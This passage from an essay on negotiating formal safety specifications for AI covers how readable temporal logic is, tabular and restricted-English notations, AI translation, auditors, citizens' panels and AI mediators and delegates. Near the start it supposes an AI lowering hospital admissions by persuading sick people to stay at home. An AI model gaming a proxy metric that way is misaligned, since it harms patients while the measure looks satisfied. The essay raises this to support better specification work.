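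Defining serious harm by hospital admissions is precise but creates a different problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxy measures like this can stop tracking what people care about once a system optimises for them. An AI system could reduce admissions by persuading sick people to stay at home. The drafters could add a clause about untreated illness, then another about people who live too far from a hospital to be admitted. Each clause would close a gap but make the text harder to check.

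Proofs are much easier to trust than specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can trust a proof far too long for them to follow, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it and they need only understand that program. No program can check a specification against what the parties intended, because their intentions are not written down anywhere else in a form a program could use.

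Some valuable purposes need only short specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A party could understand either requirement in a minute, although experts would still have to check the list of pathogens.

### How well people read formal specifications

Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The F in the medical-advice formula is one of these terms. Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles measured quantities and time limits, so it can express rules such as "between the tenth and twentieth seconds, the robot stays two metres from the wall".

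In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic formulas as readable by people, but none had tested this on human readers. So they ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

The participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of STL rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win, whether no plan could obey them, or whether they allowed a plan that loses. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best scores.

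On average they got 45% right. Half the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. That habit would be dangerous at sign-off, because a party approving a specification needs to find cases where it fails.

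In some cases, participants saw the rules laid out in indented lines, with every symbol replaced by English words. They preferred this version, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better than the rest, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help readers by making them work through examples. Before approving a set of rules, participants in two of the three groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won. To reject it, they had to draw one that obeyed the rules and lost. In one of these groups, software checked whether the routes obeyed the rules.

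Fifty-five people completed the experiment. Hurley and colleagues left out those who gave up and four who had been asked to think aloud. The rest averaged 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The groups that drew routes scored 66% and 67%, and the group that did not scored 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two experiments' overall scores are not comparable because the first offered three answers and the second offered two.

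The participants were novices playing an unfamiliar game for a few dollars, and parties to a real negotiation would have more time and more reason to concentrate. But the rules were also far simpler than a real specification, with at most 49 symbols per set in the first experiment.

People with training make mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a colloquium speaker made an error while explaining linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL, and nobody in the audience spotted it during the talk. They tested students taking a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, mostly with questions about a panel of coloured lights.

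| Group | Errors when putting LTL into English | Errors when putting English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

These were single short formulas. The drafters of a specification run a higher risk of error than the parties who can read it at all, because drafters have to write the logic.

Two of the common mistakes would matter a great deal in medicine. One was leaving out "always". A formula for "if the patient reports chest pain, advise emergency care" applies only to the first moment of a conversation unless it begins with "always", so it would not require that advice for a patient who mentioned the pain in a second message.

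The other concerns "until". In English, "give no dose until a doctor confirms the diagnosis" allows for the doctor never confirming it. In LTL, "until" also requires the confirmation to happen eventually, so the system would violate its specification if the patient never saw a doctor. Half of the first student group overlooked this requirement when they translated formulas into English.

### The specification that pilots could check

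The best evidence that a formal specification can be readable comes from TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The head of the programme at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called it the most complex system ever put into commercial aircraft electronics.

In 1990 a committee from government and industry began writing its requirements in English, while researchers at the University of California, Irvine, started a formal specification as an experiment. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes that experiment. The committee later abandoned its English version and adopted the formal one as the official specification.

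The researchers first wrote the conditions in standard logical notation, which they found natural. Their reviewers did not, and asked for something else. Replacing the logical phrases with English ones barely helped, because the reader still had to untangle the same nested "ands" and "ors". The third attempt was a table. In that format, the version of the medical-advice rule that asks users whether they can see a doctor would look like this:

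| The system may answer if | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The person can see a doctor | True | False |
| The added risk for people with doctors is at most 1 per million | True | · |
| The added risk for people without doctors is at most 1 per million | · | True |

The system may answer if everything in at least one column holds. A dot means the row doesn't matter in that case. Leveson and colleagues found that the dots exposed omissions, because reviewers had to ask whether the row really made no difference.

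After a ten-minute tutorial, experts on collision avoidance quickly found errors in the specification. When the researchers rewrote the conditions as tables, they also found logical mistakes of their own that they had missed in the original notation.

The reviewers had years of relevant experience before those ten minutes. They included FAA staff, pilots, airline representatives, and manufacturers of aircraft and of TCAS equipment. Most were not computer scientists, but they all knew how aircraft behave, and some of the engineers already used similar tables. When a row referred to an intruding aircraft's altitude, the reviewers knew what that meant and when the reading might be wrong. They also shared a goal, although they had to balance protection with avoiding unnecessary alarms.

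A table would be clearer than the formula about whose risk each limit in the medical-advice rule covers. It would not explain "added risk", which still depends on how serious harm is defined and what period is used. A doctor might think to ask about both, but most patients would have no reason to.

The TCAS project did not measure how many errors the reviewers missed. Leveson and colleagues attribute its success to a notation that matched how reviewers already thought, but they say this explanation still needed experimental testing.

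The group's later work suggests that a readable notation has limits even for specialists. *Making Formal Methods Practical*, by Zimmerman, Rodriguez and colleagues, describes how aerospace students with little or no experience of formal specifications spent about eight person-months writing one for a flight-control system similar to the MD-11 airliner's. They found each piece easy to read, but keeping the whole system accurately in mind was "challenging, if not impossible". They thought a long English specification was even worse, so avoiding formal notation would not solve the problem.

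### Rules in restricted English

Another approach is to limit the language instead of the layout. SLEEC is a notation for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that reads almost like English. Each rule has the form "when something happens, then respond", and may include an exception after "unless" or a time limit after "within". Software can check the rules for conflicts, including a rule that cannot apply without breaking another and two rules that clash only in certain situations.

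In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) used SLEEC in a negotiation about a network of body sensors that monitors patients' health. Their software translated the system's goals into rules and found a conflict. If a patient withdrew consent to some of the tracking while the system was monitoring them outdoors, the rules required it both to stop and to continue.

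Two requirements engineering experts and the system's own engineer met to resolve this. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed that after a patient reduced their consent, the system would anonymise the data and transmit it differently. They also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking.

The software worked as intended, and the three participants found a compromise that a patient might well have accepted. But no patient was present, and the requirement the participants removed had protected a patient's right to withdraw consent. Silva Junior and colleagues describe SLEEC as accessible to lawyers, ethicists and doctors, but no one from these professions took part in the session, and the study did not measure how accurately such readers understand the rules.

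A reader of SLEEC rules must still trust the definitions behind the words. The medical-advice rule could be written in this style as:

when MedicalQuestion and addedRisk > 1 then Decline

Anybody can follow that sentence, but all three choices in the formula are now part of the meaning of "addedRisk", which the conflict checker would not analyze.

### Translation by AI

AI systems can translate between plain language and formal specifications, so a party could describe what it wants, have a model write the formula, and then read a plain-language translation of that formula. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), for example, describes a system for STL in which users check and correct a specification without reading any formal syntax.

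A fluent explanation should be easier to understand than the word-for-word version that failed to help Siu and colleagues' participants. It could also point out implications, such as that a patient admitted to hospital on day 31 does not count. However, the party has to trust the model to mention whatever matters to the party. If the model formalizes "serious harm" as "death or admission within 30 days" and then translates that back into "serious harm", the party will see its own words and approve them.

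Using one model for everything makes this more likely. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) warn in their position paper, *The Specification Paradox*, that an AI system can carry a single reading of an ambiguous requirement into the code, the tests and the documentation. All three then agree, which looks like confirmation. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to examine work less critically because it is fluent and well organised.

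Even carefully prepared formal specifications contain errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) concerns AI systems that translate descriptions of programs into formal specifications, and includes a test set of 300 reference problems written for the proof checker Lean. One researcher compared all 300 with their plain descriptions, without AI help. This review and a later attempt at a proof found errors in 22 problems (7.3%). In the cases that only the review caught, a proof of the wrong statement had already succeeded.

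If each clause of a specification independently had a 7.3% chance of containing an error, a 100-clause specification would have about seven errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 2,000. With a 1% error rate per clause, that chance would be only 37%.

Better models will lower these rates. But even a model that made no logical errors could choose a period that one of the parties would have rejected, such as 7 days instead of 30.

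### Judging examples instead of formulas

Parties can also test a specification against particular cases without reading it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which software starts with a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user examples of a system's behaviour. The user labels each example acceptable or unacceptable, and the software discards every formula that classifies it differently. If each answer eliminated half the remaining candidates, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million.

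This works well for the hidden choices in the medical-advice rule, because the software can turn each one into a question that most people could answer:

- A patient takes the recommended drug and goes into hospital on day 40. Does that count?
- A patient's kidneys fail after two years, without a hospital stay. Does that count?
- An answer prevents 28 cases of serious harm per million among people without doctors and causes 2 per million among people with doctors. May the system give it to everyone?

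Judging one case is also easier than judging a whole rule. The software looks for revealing examples, which readers in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had to think of themselves.

Mistaken answers can do lasting damage, though. *CEDAR* (2026) used a similar approach to teach an AI system rules in the video game Minecraft, such as sleeping at night. Each rule required four to eight corrections from a person, and *CEDAR* warns that one wrong correction can make the system learn the wrong specification. Someone who answers each question correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Asking important questions twice, in different words, would catch some of the mistakes.

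All of those corrections came from one expert, who was also one of the researchers, so the experiment did not show what happens when people disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* also assumes a teacher who knows the right behaviour, which the parties to a negotiation do not have. People with and without doctors may give opposite answers to the third question above, and no formula would then fit both sets of answers. Finding that disagreement is still useful, because the parties can then negotiate a drafting choice that had gone unnoticed.

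The parties must also trust that at least one candidate formula is good. If every candidate ignores harm to third parties, no question will distinguish between them on that point, so nobody will be asked about the person who wants to poison a relative.

### Relying on auditors

Most parties will have to rely on someone who can read the formal text. ARIA planned for this in its Safeguarded AI programme, which originally included a shared platform where experts could write and audit world models and specifications. The Level 5 specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe also depend on such experts, because AI writes parts of them and people check those parts.

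The *AuXSpec* reviewer found 21 of the 22 known errors, although nobody knows how many errors both the review and the proofs missed. The reviewer also had a clear description to compare each problem with, but an auditor of the medical-advice rule would have only the parties' plain-language agreement, which all four versions of the formula satisfy.

Auditing a specification in parts, as Level 5 requires, can also miss mistakes that arise when the parts are combined. One auditor might approve a definition of serious harm that includes kidney failure, and another might approve a 30-day limit that suits most drug reactions. Each would be right about their own part, but the combined specification would exclude kidney failure that takes two years to develop.

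A party that cannot check an auditor's work has to judge the auditor by things like qualifications, past results and who is paying. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. If patients' groups could also appoint one, with the same access to the specification and the world model, that auditor would have a reason to look for errors that favour the developer, so those errors would be more likely to be found.

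## Which parts of the method can be kept

An auditor who works for patients would make an unreadable specification easier to trust, but would not reduce the number of parties or help them agree. More ambitiously, the organisers could write a specification for one domain at a time, divide the specification into a common core and local rules, hand the negotiation to a panel of citizens, or let AI systems do some of the negotiating.

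### One domain at a time

Narrowing the scope lets the organisers list the parties again. For example, a specification might cover only an AI system that balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid. The National Energy System Operator runs the grid, Ofgem regulates it, the generating and network companies hold licences, and the charity Citizens Advice has a statutory role representing consumers. The operator is a real client that can test the system, refuse it, and carry on balancing the grid as it does today, so a failed negotiation leaves everyone roughly where they started. The world model is also easier to build, because engineers can predict how a grid responds to losing a generator far better than how a patient responds to advice.

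ARIA originally planned part of its programme along these lines, with applications in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Its call for proposals, ARIA (2024), offered £5.4 million for ten teams. It invited both product developers and the organisations that would use the products, whose involvement gives a project something close to a client.

For cybersecurity, where the programme now starts, Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that a proof about a narrow domain can hold in practice. We can learn little from it about negotiation, because nobody with a legitimate interest in a helicopter wants its software to have security holes.

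Clinical trials involve more conflict. Patients may want a promising drug quickly, while the regulator wants enough data to be sure it works. But each participant consents individually and can leave. If one person refuses, the trial continues without them, so participants can veto their own exposure to risk but not everybody else's.

That choice isn't available on a power grid. In August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of output from two British power stations, automatic equipment cut off more than a million customers to protect the rest. A specification for an AI system that runs the grid would have to set the order in which customers are disconnected. Limiting a specification to one domain doesn't remove the conflict over that order, but it does mean there is a regulator who can settle it.

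Even then, agreement can be slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* how the United States took 20 years to change a single national rule, the one for allocating donated kidneys. Critics had objected that the old rule treated older patients unfairly and neglected differences in medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in repeated public consultations, and the new rule, which weighs ten variables, was widely praised.

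A larger difficulty is that people use general-purpose systems for everything. If a hospital's AI system declines to answer a question because of its specification, the patient can ask a public chatbot that has no such specification. Domains also overlap. A specification for home dialysis might assume that power cuts last less than an hour, while the grid's specification allows four-hour cuts. Both systems could be proven to meet their specifications, and a patient could still die. LaCroix argues that conflicts of value and imbalances of power grow systematically as models become more general and reach more kinds of people. On that view, domain-limited specifications work best for narrower systems, which have the least need for a global negotiation.

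### A common core and local rules

A specification for a general-purpose system could let each country or community settle most questions with its own rules. Its core would contain only what has to be the same everywhere.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, provide a theoretical basis for this. They start from the approach they reject, which is to add up everybody's preferences. Its best-known justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences and the AI system's own obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum:

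U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight it receives, and so on for all n people.

The theorem does not fix the weights. In the medical example, answering adds 2 cases of serious harm per million among people with doctors and prevents 28 per million among people without. If the groups are equal in size and nothing else matters, answering gives the better weighted total unless a person with a doctor counts more than 14 times as much as a person without one. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial chooser would assume an equal chance of being anyone. People who know they have a doctor may not accept that assumption.

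Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people often have no settled preference between two options, and that comparing one person's gain with another's requires a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the mathematics. They also think that no developer who could build a system that impartially maximises the satisfaction of everyone's preferences has an incentive to do so.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, negotiated by the stakeholders, instead of people's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without imposing unreasonable costs on others. Developers already do something similar when they ask people to rate responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, since the raters are applying a standard rather than reporting what they personally want. Such a standard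 can differ greatly from users' preferences. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a fair standard could still give copyright holders a veto.

For the medical-advice rule, the parties could distinguish a system that acts as a reference book from one that acts as a pharmacist. They could set δ for each role and borrow from standards the medical professions have already debated. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up this idea and adds that communities with different views of the good life should have "true authorship" of the models that serve them. Audrey Tang's essay in AI Frontiers proposes assistants tuned to a community's history, dialect and norms, and trained to give answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

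Professional standards differ between countries, which is one reason to have local rules. Britain and Australia, for example, don't need each other's agreement to set their rules on low-dose codeine. British pharmacies sell it without a prescription, while Australia has required one since 2018.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that when the parties cannot agree, each group can run its own AI system by its own standards if the system barely affects outsiders. The groups then lose only the benefits of cooperating. Disagreement becomes dangerous when one group's system substantially harms others. Specification writers can use the same test to decide which clauses to share. Clauses whose effects spread beyond one group belong in the core, and the rest can be local.

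The test puts some of the most disputed clauses in the core. Suppose country A, where nearly everyone has a doctor, sets δ at 1 per million, and country B, where few people have one, sets it at 5 per million. For someone with a doctor, an answer that adds 2 per million breaks A's rule but satisfies B's.

| Case | A's rule | B's rule | What the core would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident of A, who has a doctor, asks the question while working in B | Decline | Answer | Whether the rule follows the person or the place |
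| A doctor in A uses the system to treat a patient in B by video | Decline | Answer | Whether the rule follows the doctor or the patient |
| Resistant bacteria spread from B to A | Restrict antibiotics | Recommend antibiotics freely | How much harm one country's answers may cause in another |

If the system applies the stricter rule whenever both could apply, A's rule will govern some of B's patients. If it applies the rule of the place where the user appears to be, people in A can get B's answers by routing their connection through B. Customs officers can stop a packet of codeine at the border, but an answer from an AI system is much harder to stop.

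The antibiotics case is even harder, because B's patients get the benefit and A's patients bear part of the harm. The two countries would have to negotiate that clause with no higher authority to settle it. Local rules also move some of the conflict inside each country. For example, a few people in A have no doctor, and a national majority can overrule them as easily as a global one could.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could fill gaps by following norms that the parties *would* agree on if they negotiated. This is a sensible way to handle a case that nobody foresaw. But if it replaced negotiation, the parties would no longer sign off on the norms, because someone else would decide what they would have accepted.

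### A panel that negotiates for everyone

A panel of a few hundred people, chosen by lottery, can meet, debate and finish its work. Sampling error will leave out some small groups, and the lottery cannot include future people, although members can take their point of view. It is harder to explain what gives the panel authority over people who did not choose it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) calls this a legitimacy gap, because representatives make decisions that people would otherwise make themselves.

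Authority can pass from a population to a panel and back in five steps:

1. A parliament or government sets the question and undertakes to respond. If a developer does this instead, it decides what is open to negotiation.
2. A lottery picks the members. This treats people equally, but only if those who accept resemble those who don't. The membership of Taiwan's panel, for example, depended partly on who replied to the organisers' text messages.
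3. The members hear evidence and change their minds. The rest of the population has not heard it, so the panel's final view may differ from that of the people it was meant to mirror.
4. The body that set the question adopts, amends or ignores the recommendation.
5. The public can reject the result in a referendum, or vote out the politicians who adopted it.

Ireland completed all five steps. Its government set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, whose 99 ordinary members recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66% of voters supported the constitutional change in 2018. France's climate convention of 2019–20 lost much of its authority at the fourth step. President Macron had promised to pass on its 150 members' proposals "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

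A world panel on the medical-advice rule would have only the second and third steps, because the others need a parliament or an electorate. It would be better for many countries to put the same question to their own panels, each reporting to its own parliament. Governments could then write the results the panels agreed on into the common core with some confidence, and each country could adopt a local rule where the panels disagreed.

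Panels are also better at judging than at bargaining. A WinWin stakeholder can trade concessions because an organisation backs the offer. A panel member from a rural district might accept a stricter δ in return for more clinics, but nobody else on the panel has a budget to build them. Delegates from health ministries and patients' associations could make such promises, and their organisations could dismiss them for a bad deal. They would be less independent than people chosen by lottery, so it would be reasonable for delegates to bargain and a panel to review what they agree.

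### AI systems as mediators

Panels are slow and expensive, but AI systems can do some of a moderator's work. The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who discussed social and political questions in small groups.

Each participant writes an opinion, and then:

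1. One language model drafts a set of candidate group statements.
2. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that can name a winner even when majorities form a cycle.
4. The participants criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

In the published experiments, participants also ranked the leading candidates themselves. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

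Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups disagreed less after AI-mediated discussion, but not after discussion without a mediator. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the British population. The AI system's advantage over human mediators was modest, but it also took seconds rather than minutes.

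The groups had at most five members. In the later paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking approval from a much larger group may produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the results. People could inspect the statements at every level, which they could not do if one model processed 1,000 opinions at once.

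This arrangement can greatly distort the result if each stage follows its majority. A view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. The world's population would need about ten levels, and a view held by 0.6% of people (0.6¹⁰) could in principle win. The Habermas Machine handles this better than a simple majority vote because it tries to include dissenting views, and after the critiques it gave minorities slightly more influence than their numbers warranted. Nobody has shown that this protection would last through ten rounds of summarising.

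Another objection is to consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus conflicts with deliberation as Habermas understood it. For safety specifications, the practical danger is vagueness. A statement that everyone endorses may leave out δ, which would make it useless to a verifier.

Tessler and colleagues present the system's statements as proposals for people to accept, change or reject, not as binding decisions, and they assume that participants give their sincere opinions. They describe the system's use in negotiations between countries as speculative, and would leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing practice. They also point out that a useful output can be "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y". This is very close to an issue in WinWin, and would be more useful to the people drafting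 a specification than a statement that everyone likes.

### AI systems as delegates

A mediator still needs people to write and read, whereas an AI delegate can do this on a person's behalf. Low and colleagues built a public platform, Habermolt, to see how this works. A delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, joins discussions when it judges that it has enough information, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. Users can correct anything it has written, and a weekly email flags a contribution that may misrepresent them.

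By the time of the study, 159 delegates had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone resembled each other more (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical in direction) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users interviewed may have been unusual, but the pattern suggests that delegates often supply the model's own view where they lack the user's.

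Only 8 of the 91 people whose delegates ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the platform cannot distinguish satisfaction from inattention. It also places each new statement in the middle of every existing delegate's ranking, where it stays until that delegate next takes part, so people who have never seen the statement are counted as lukewarm about it.

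Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI models as judges. The platform's own method scored best for representing the delegates' views, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on, where 2 means a direction without details. A model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about whether its statement still represented the delegates. Judging on the delegates' behalf, one preferred it to a plain summary in 26% of comparisons and the other in 87%. Because the judges disagreed this much, an AI judge's approval is a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

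### AI systems that negotiate requirements

Other researchers have automated the software negotiation. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five AI agents, all running on the same small model, argue for safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness and responsibility. The agents start from a project description of 58 to 323 words.

In one case, the safety agent proposed giving a self-driving car up to 500 milliseconds to combine and check its sensor readings, while the efficiency agent required 30. After three rounds they reached a design with a fast check that finishes within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, a thorough check that runs separately when something looks wrong, and a fallback that lets the car keep planning meanwhile. This is a good WinWin option because it serves both interests instead of setting a single limit between 30 and 500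 milliseconds.

Such successes were in the minority. The QUARE system resolved 25% of the conflicts it detected, compared with 67% for an earlier system called MARE. But QUARE detected 3.2 times as many, so for every 100 conflicts that MARE found, it resolved 67, while QUARE found 320 and resolved 80. QUARE passed the remaining 240 to a formula that takes a weighted sum of the five qualities. The weights are equal unless someone changes them, which brings back the question that Harsanyi's theorem left open.

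On compliance, the main test score, QUARE's requirements at least partly satisfied 98.2% of the relevant clauses in industry standards, compared with about 48% for the earlier systems. The gap is partly due to QUARE having a step that looks up those clauses, which the earlier systems lack. Two people who scored a sample of 74 requirements found that QUARE had a much smaller advantage in ease of verification (4.27 against about 4.0) than an AI judge had found (4.97 against 3.95).

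The same group's ArgRE system adds a formal record of the argument. Its rule accepts a proposal if every objection to it has been successfully answered. Three independent raters gave ArgRE's justifications an average of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without the formal record. However, ArgRE could reconstruct the complete history of only 41% of the accepted requirements. Acceptance under the rule also doesn't always mean agreement. In the sensor example, the rule accepted both the original 500-millisecond proposal and the final design, because the objections to the original had been successfully answered, and a later step had to merge the two.

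These benchmarks measure the quality of documents. No passenger, pedestrian or car company took part in the sensor negotiation, so none of them consented to the result. Cheng and colleagues state that they did not test whether ArgRE's negotiations represent real stakeholders' conflicts. A more capable model would probably write better requirements, but it could not accept a risk for someone else. The systems are most useful before a negotiation, when they can show the real parties where their demands conflict and suggest what to do about it.

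### Techniques that work at any size

Four of the techniques in these systems come from WinWin and do not need everyone's consent: stating each conflict explicitly, generating options, recording reasons, and tracing each clause to the interest it serves. For the medical-advice rule, an entry could look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Clause | The system asks whether the person can see a doctor, and the limit is 1 per million for each group |
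| Interest it serves | People with doctors, who would otherwise bear an added risk of 2 per million |
| Conflict | People without doctors fear misclassification, and others object to the question on grounds of privacy |
| Options rejected | An average limit of 1 per million, or a limit of 2 for each group |
| Reason | The drafters thought they could correct misclassification more easily than compensate people for an unlimited risk |
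| Decision | Who chose the clause, by what rule, and who still objects |

The amount of work depends mainly on the number of clauses and distinct arguments. A specification with 100 clauses needs about 100 entries whether it applies to a town or the world. A larger population will raise more objections, but many will be the same, and software can group them.

The last row differs most from WinWin because it keeps an objection on the record after the decision. People without doctors can then see that the drafters considered their interest and overruled it, and can challenge the reason if misclassification proves common. This fits LaCroix's view that institutions must manage such conflicts continually.

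Tracing can extend to individual answers. Tang describes prototypes in which a model's output cites the clause that guided it. If the system declined to answer a question, the person who asked it could look up the clause, the interest behind it and the person or body to complain to.

A record can still contain a false reason or an interest that nobody holds, so the organisers should ask real members of each group to check the entries about it. These techniques make it easier to see what the choice of δ involves and who made it, but they don't determine δ.

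### What each repair restores

The table shows how far each repair brings back the five conditions that the WinWin projects relied on.

| Condition | One domain | Core and local rules | Citizens' panel | AI mediators and delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, known parties | Yes: organisers can name the operator, the regulator and most affected groups | Partly: each local list is shorter, but the core still affects everyone | Mostly: a few hundred members can negotiate, but small groups may be missing | No: software handles more opinions but does not find people who never give one |
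| A client and a contract | Yes: the operator can refuse the system and the regulator can enforce the terms | Partly: governments can enforce local rules, but no one can enforce the core worldwide | Only if a parliament or government undertakes to act on the result | No: a group statement binds nobody |
| Parties present or reachable | Mostly: companies can attend, but consumers need a representative | Partly: local bodies can reach residents, but not outsiders whom their rules affect | Partly: members are present, but everyone else depends on them | Partly: a delegate is always available, but its user may never check it |
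| Good faith | Partly: the parties deal with each other for years, and a regulator can inspect their claims | Partly: neighbours can check each other, but a country may relax its rules to attract developers | Partly: a lottery is hard to pack, but interested parties can still mislead members | No: the systems rely on sincere opinions and cannot ensure them |
| A text the parties understand | Mostly: specialists know the terms, though consumers may not | Partly: local norms are familiar, but their interaction with the core may not be | Partly: members have time and expert help, which the public lacks | Partly: software can explain a text, but someone has to check the explanation |
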